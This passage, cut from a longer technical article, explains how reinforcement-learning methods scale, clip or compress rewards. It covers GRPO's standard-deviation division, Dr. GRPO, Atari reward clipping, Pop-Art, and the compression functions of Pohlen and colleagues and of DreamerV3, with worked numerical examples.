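| 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.36 |
| 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.12 |

In the first pair, the arcsine ranks the even model higher, as the logarithm does when the reward is the probability of a reference answer. In the second pair, the arcsine ranks the uneven model higher because the last few points before a perfect score raise the arcsine so much. The logarithm would rank the model with 0.76 on both questions higher.

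Davis and Recht point out that these conflicts disappear if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, because a success rate of 1 on every question is then optimal under either objective. They see no reason to prefer any such transformation to plain p, and compare the dispute to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better choice depends on the task.

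A large ε weakens the effect. Without ε, the division gives a question with a 1 percent success rate 5 times the weight of one with a 50 percent success rate. The ratio falls to 3 with ε = 0.1 and to 1.4 with ε = 1. Changing ε, which is added to prevent 0/0, can therefore also shift training between the two objectives, though the usual tiny values keep it close to the arcsine objective.

### The effect in small groups

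The arcsine objective assumes large groups, but many training runs use only 8 or 16 answers per question. If a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, its standard deviation is at least 0.331, so dividing by it multiplies the scores by at most 3.02. In an evenly split group, the factor is 2. The table shows how much extra weight the division gives a hard question compared with one that has a 50 percent success rate.

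| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 1.4 |

In groups of eight, the extra weight never exceeds about 1.4, however hard the question is. In groups of 64 it can reach 4.

Training data from *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) fit this calculation. In a GRPO run with groups of eight, the mean factor was 2.84 for the hardest questions, 17 percent higher than the 2.43 for easy ones. How often a question produced a mixed group mattered much more. The hardest questions contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run and the easy ones to 5.26. A question with a 1 percent success rate gets at least one right answer in only 8 percent of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from it in the other groups, with or without the division.

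Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 answers for its average update to reach 95 percent of its large-group value when the question's success rate is 50 percent, and 69 answers when the rate is 5 percent. For hard questions, a larger group may therefore help more than any change to the denominator, although it takes more computation.

### Dropping the division or keeping it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for dropping the division. They call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean, so it needs no ε, and its objective is the average success rate. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that dividing by a small standard deviation can also make the updates unstable. This is a serious concern for continuous rewards, but less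 so for right-or-wrong rewards in small groups, where the standard deviation is either zero or not small.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while keeping the model's reasoning performance. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by answer length as well as the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by length had reduced the penalty per word for long wrong answers, so removing it is the more likely reason for the shorter answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation.

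The best argument for keeping the division is that it helps the model learn questions it rarely gets right. As the success rate p approaches 0, the update without division shrinks in proportion to p, while the update with division, for a large group, shrinks only in proportion to √p. At a success rate of 1 percent, the update's strength is about 0.01 without division and 0.1 with it. The designer could raise the learning rate instead, but that would strengthen the updates for all questions.

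Bay and Yearick tested this in a simulation with 6,000 questions. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each question in the simulation had its own adjustable success rate, so learning one couldn't help or harm another. In a language model, all the questions share the same weights, so extra training on hard questions could lower the success rate on others.

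They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates. The division raised the share of the training signal coming from extremely easy and hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. The increase is probably smaller in groups of eight, for the reason given in the table above. In 44 percent of groups that size, the answers would be all correct or all wrong, and the model would learn nothing from them.

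These 2026 results make the size of the effect clearer, but they don't establish which version trains a better language model. The most useful experiment would train one model twice on the same questions, changing only the division, and report success rates separately for easy, medium and hard questions. It should include groups of 8 and 64, because the two objectives differ much less in small groups.

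For continuous rewards, the choice also depends on whether differences in scale are meaningful. Suppose the two answers to one question have rewards of 1 and 1.1, and the two answers to another have rewards of 10 and 20. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives scores of about +1 and −1 in both groups. Without that division, the second question has 100 times as much influence. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning programs more commonly divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions. This preserves the hundredfold difference within the batch, and the denominator is close to zero only when nearly all the rewards in the batch are the same.

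## Clipping and compressing large rewards: the evidence from Atari games

Atari games show most directly how limiting large rewards changes an agent's behaviour. The reward is the change in the game's score, which involves no division, but its size varies widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. Researchers who want one agent design to learn every game have to bring the rewards to a similar size, and their methods also work on ratios that become very large when the denominator is near zero.

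### Counting rewards instead of adding them up

A deep Q-network (DQN) combines Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the return of each action from screen images. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. The 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers. Both methods keep rewards at a similar size across games, so one learning rate can work for all of them. The drawback, noted in the 2013 paper, is that the agent can't tell rewards of different sizes apart.

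An agent trained on clipped rewards therefore maximises how often it scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). A 1,600-point ghost is worth 64 pellets, but after clipping, two pellets are worth more than the ghost. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes every policy that hits at least one pin optimal.

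Agents trained with clipped rewards still play many Atari games well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit the design of many of these games. A designer can't count on this with a ratio such as one over the distance to a target, because once the reward reaches the clipping limit, the agent has no incentive to get closer.

### Pop-Art: removing the clip

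Without clipping, the updates to the network's weights vary too much for any single learning rate. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured, on 57 games, the typical size of the gradient, which determines the size of each update. Across all but the most extreme 5 percent of games, this size varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping and almost 10,000 with clipping.

Their method, Pop-Art, reduced this to less than a factor of 100 without clipping the rewards. The network learns from targets, each of which is a reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network to predict

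(target − μ)/σ

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. For example, if the network predicts 5 points for an action and the new μ and σ are 100 and 50, the last layer's output becomes (5 − 100)/50 = −1.9, which still converts back to 5 points. The agent maximises the real score, so the optimal policy is the same as in the game with unclipped rewards.

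Pop-Art computes the variance with the same subtraction as the trading reward. The result can be close to zero, so van Hasselt and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit on it.

The table compares an agent that clips its rewards with one that uses Pop-Art instead.

| Game | Clipped | Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
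| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent gave ghosts no more priority than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents give little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. The Pop-Art agent therefore takes the large reward without regard to the rest of the game.

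Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The two agents differ in more than how they treat rewards, though, because DQN also clips the prediction errors it learns from and the Pop-Art agent doesn't. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) separates these two differences better. It trained a single agent on all 57 games and measured the median score on a scale where 100 percent is human level.

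| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | about 60% | close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Rescaling the targets helped in both columns, and clipping didn't lower the median in either row. Clipping clearly changes what agents do, but there is little evidence that it makes them worse overall on these games.

Pop-Art also doesn't work at every reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of a simple game called Catch by different constants. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard agent scored 0.002 and the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both agents scored about the same as random play.

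### Division by a small number in the scores

Although the games' rewards contain no division, the usual way of comparing agents across games does:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

For Video Pinball, van Hasselt and colleagues list a random score of 16,257 and a human score of 17,668, so the denominator of the normalised score is only 1,411. Dividing by it turns the clipped agent's lead of about 254,000 points over the Pop-Art agent into 18,000 percent. They report that Pop-Art improved the normalised score by 0.4 percent at the median and 34 percent on average. With the random score in their table, the average would be about −260 percent. The published average is consistent with a random score near zero for that game.

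In Pohlen and colleagues' table, the random and human scores for Double Dunk are both −16.0, so the normalisation formula divides by zero unless the unrounded scores differ. For Video Pinball, the random score is higher than the human one, which makes the denominator negative and gives better agents lower normalised scores. Medians are much safer than means because a few extreme games barely affect them.

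### Compressing the prediction

Pohlen and colleagues leave the rewards alone and compress what the network predicts, with the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

It turns a return of 1 into 0.42, 100 into 10.0 and 10,000 into 199. For each move, the program

- takes the network's compressed prediction for the best next action
- converts it back to points with the inverse of h
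- multiplies it by gamma and adds the raw reward
- compresses the sum with h and trains the network to predict the result

For example, a prediction of 2.417 converts back to 10 points. With a reward of 5 and gamma at 0.999, the sum is 5 + 0.999 × 10 = 14.99, which compresses to a new target of 3.149. The program adds rewards in points and compresses only the sum.

The constant ε is not an epsilon guard here. It gives h a slope of at least 0.01 everywhere, so an error in a compressed prediction can grow at most a hundredfold when the program converts it back. But the inverse does divide by ε:

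h⁻¹(x) = sign(x) × (((√(1 + 4εa) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1), where a = |x| + 1 + ε

When x is near zero, the program subtracts 1 from about 1.02 and divides by 0.02. In float32, the subtraction can cause a rounding error of about 0.00001 points, which is harmless in games where the smallest reward is one point. For much smaller rewards, the designer can replace the inner fraction with 2a/(√(1 + 4εa) + 1). This expression is equal in exact arithmetic, but it avoids the subtraction and works when ε is zero.

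### Why randomness breaks the guarantee

Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the compressed predictions converge to h(Q), where Q is the true best return for each action. They do so because h⁻¹ exactly undoes h at the next state, which leaves the ordinary equation for Q with h applied to both sides. Since h is strictly increasing, the best action still has the highest prediction, so the optimal policy stays the same.

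When outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed values, which differs from the compressed value of the average. Suppose one action always earns 9 points, another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the episode ends after either one. The gamble earns 10 points on average, so it is optimal.

| Action | True average | Average of h | Converted back to points |
|---|---|---|---|
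| Safe | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Gamble | 10 | 1.89 | 7.0 |

The agent therefore chooses the safe action. More training wouldn't help, because the network has learned its targets correctly. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) notes more generally that such an update rule defines its own values, which may differ from the original ones.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the predictions still converge in random environments, but their proof requires gamma below about 0.02, and they train with 0.999. This may matter less in Atari than elsewhere, since the console is deterministic by design, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes. But many researchers now add randomness on purpose. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25.

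Compression also changes which errors have the most effect on training. A one-point error changes the compressed value by about 0.4 near zero, but by only 0.015 near 10,000. *Return-based Scaling* describes this as a shift in the emphasis of learning.

The full system, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. To measure what the compression contributed, Pohlen and colleagues removed it and retrained on six games. They report learning curves but no table of scores, and describe performance without compression as stable but significantly worse. Performance was also significantly worse when they replaced compression with Pop-Art. They suggest that the demonstrations put large rewards into the training data before Pop-Art had adapted its mean and spread, so the result may not apply to agents that learn without demonstrations. According to *Adapting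 to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression then became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, the leading agent at the time.

### What DreamerV3 compresses

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It uses the function

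symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which behaves like a logarithm for large values, leaves small ones almost unchanged and has no singular state at zero. DreamerV3 applies symlog directly only to observations that consist of lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint positions. It compresses them when they enter the model and when the model learns to reconstruct them.

For rewards and returns, the network instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values between about −485 million and 485 million. The inverse of symlog determines the spacing of these values, so they lie close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. If two neighbouring values are 402 and 1,096, a target of 1,000 becomes a weight of 14 percent on the lower one and 86 percent on the higher. The program reads out a prediction as the weighted average, in ordinary units. Averages over random outcomes therefore come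 out right, and the gamble between 0 and 20 gets its correct value of 10. (One passage in the paper gives the reward predictor a squared error on symlog values instead, but the summary of the design describes the method above.)

The part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions also divides returns by max(1, S), where S is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. The lower limit of 1 is an epsilon guard, but far larger than the usual constants. Hafner and colleagues chose it because S can be close to zero when rewards are rare, and dividing by S would then amplify noise, as happens in GRPO when rewards are nearly identical. The division doesn't change which policy has the highest return, but it changes how much weight returns have relative to a small bonus for random exploration.

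*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint) argues that symlog avoids cutting off large targets and having to adjust the network's weights when new extreme values appear. Researchers still haven't settled on one method. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for training but reports the raw scores, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses DreamerV3, the algorithm introduced in the 2023 preprint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, says that clipping is often acceptable but isn't the same as optimising the original score.

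### One reward of 1,000 or ten rewards of 1

Suppose an agent can earn either 1,000 points once or 1 point on each of ten steps, with no discounting. For the case where the 1,000 points are uncertain, the last column of the table gives the probability of success above which the agent prefers to try for them.

| Method | 1,000 once | 1 on ten steps | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
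| Rewards clipped at 1 | 1 | 10 | never enough |
| ln(1 + reward) at each step | 6.91 | 6.93 | never enough |
| Predictions compressed with h | 40.6 | 2.42 | 5.9% |
| Predictions compressed with symlog, squared error | 6.91 | 2.40 | 35% |
| DreamerV3's weighted average | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Clipping makes the ten small rewards ten times as good as the large one. Taking the logarithm at each step also favours them, but only by 0.02. Both methods reverse the order for the same reason as in the earlier example with two paths.

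Compressing the predictions keeps the options in the right order as long as the 1,000 is certain. On the last of the ten steps, the prediction is h(1) = 0.42. One step earlier, the program converts this back to 1, adds the reward of 1 and compresses the sum to h(2) = 0.75. By the first step, the prediction is h(10) = 2.42. Randomness makes the agent too cautious. If the 1,000 has a 3 percent chance, it is worth 30 points on average, but an agent that uses h still prefers the certain 10.

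### Infinite and false rewards

When a singular state gives an infinite reward, only clipping the reward itself makes it finite. Both h and symlog map infinity to infinity. Pop-Art's running mean becomes infinite, and its variance becomes infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. DreamerV3 can't predict a return above about 485 million, so it can predict the same return for all policies whose true returns are higher, including infinite ones.

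Compressing predictions doesn't help either when every reward is finite but the return is infinite. This happens when the hand halves a cube's remaining angle at every step and earns one over that angle. The reward doubles each step, so with gamma at 0.99, looking one step further ahead multiplies the return by roughly 1.98. That adds about 0.68 to the return's symlog, so the compressed prediction grows slowly but without limit.

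Taking the symlog of a wrong reward doesn't correct it. In the cart example, rounding turned a correct reward of 714 into 1,024. The symlogs of these two numbers, 6.57 and 6.93, are close, but the program still converts 6.93 back to 1,024.

Pop-Art limits the immediate damage from a false reward. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, no rescaled target can exceed 100. But the false reward also changes how later targets are rescaled. If targets normally average 2 with a spread of 1, a single false target of 1,000 raises the estimated spread to 10. By van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis, updates to every layer except the last then shrink about a hundredfold, and the estimated variance takes around 46,000 updates to fall back to twice its normal value. If the agent can produce the false reward at any time, the action that produces it still gets the highest predicted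 value, much as with a false timing under a capped speed-up reward.
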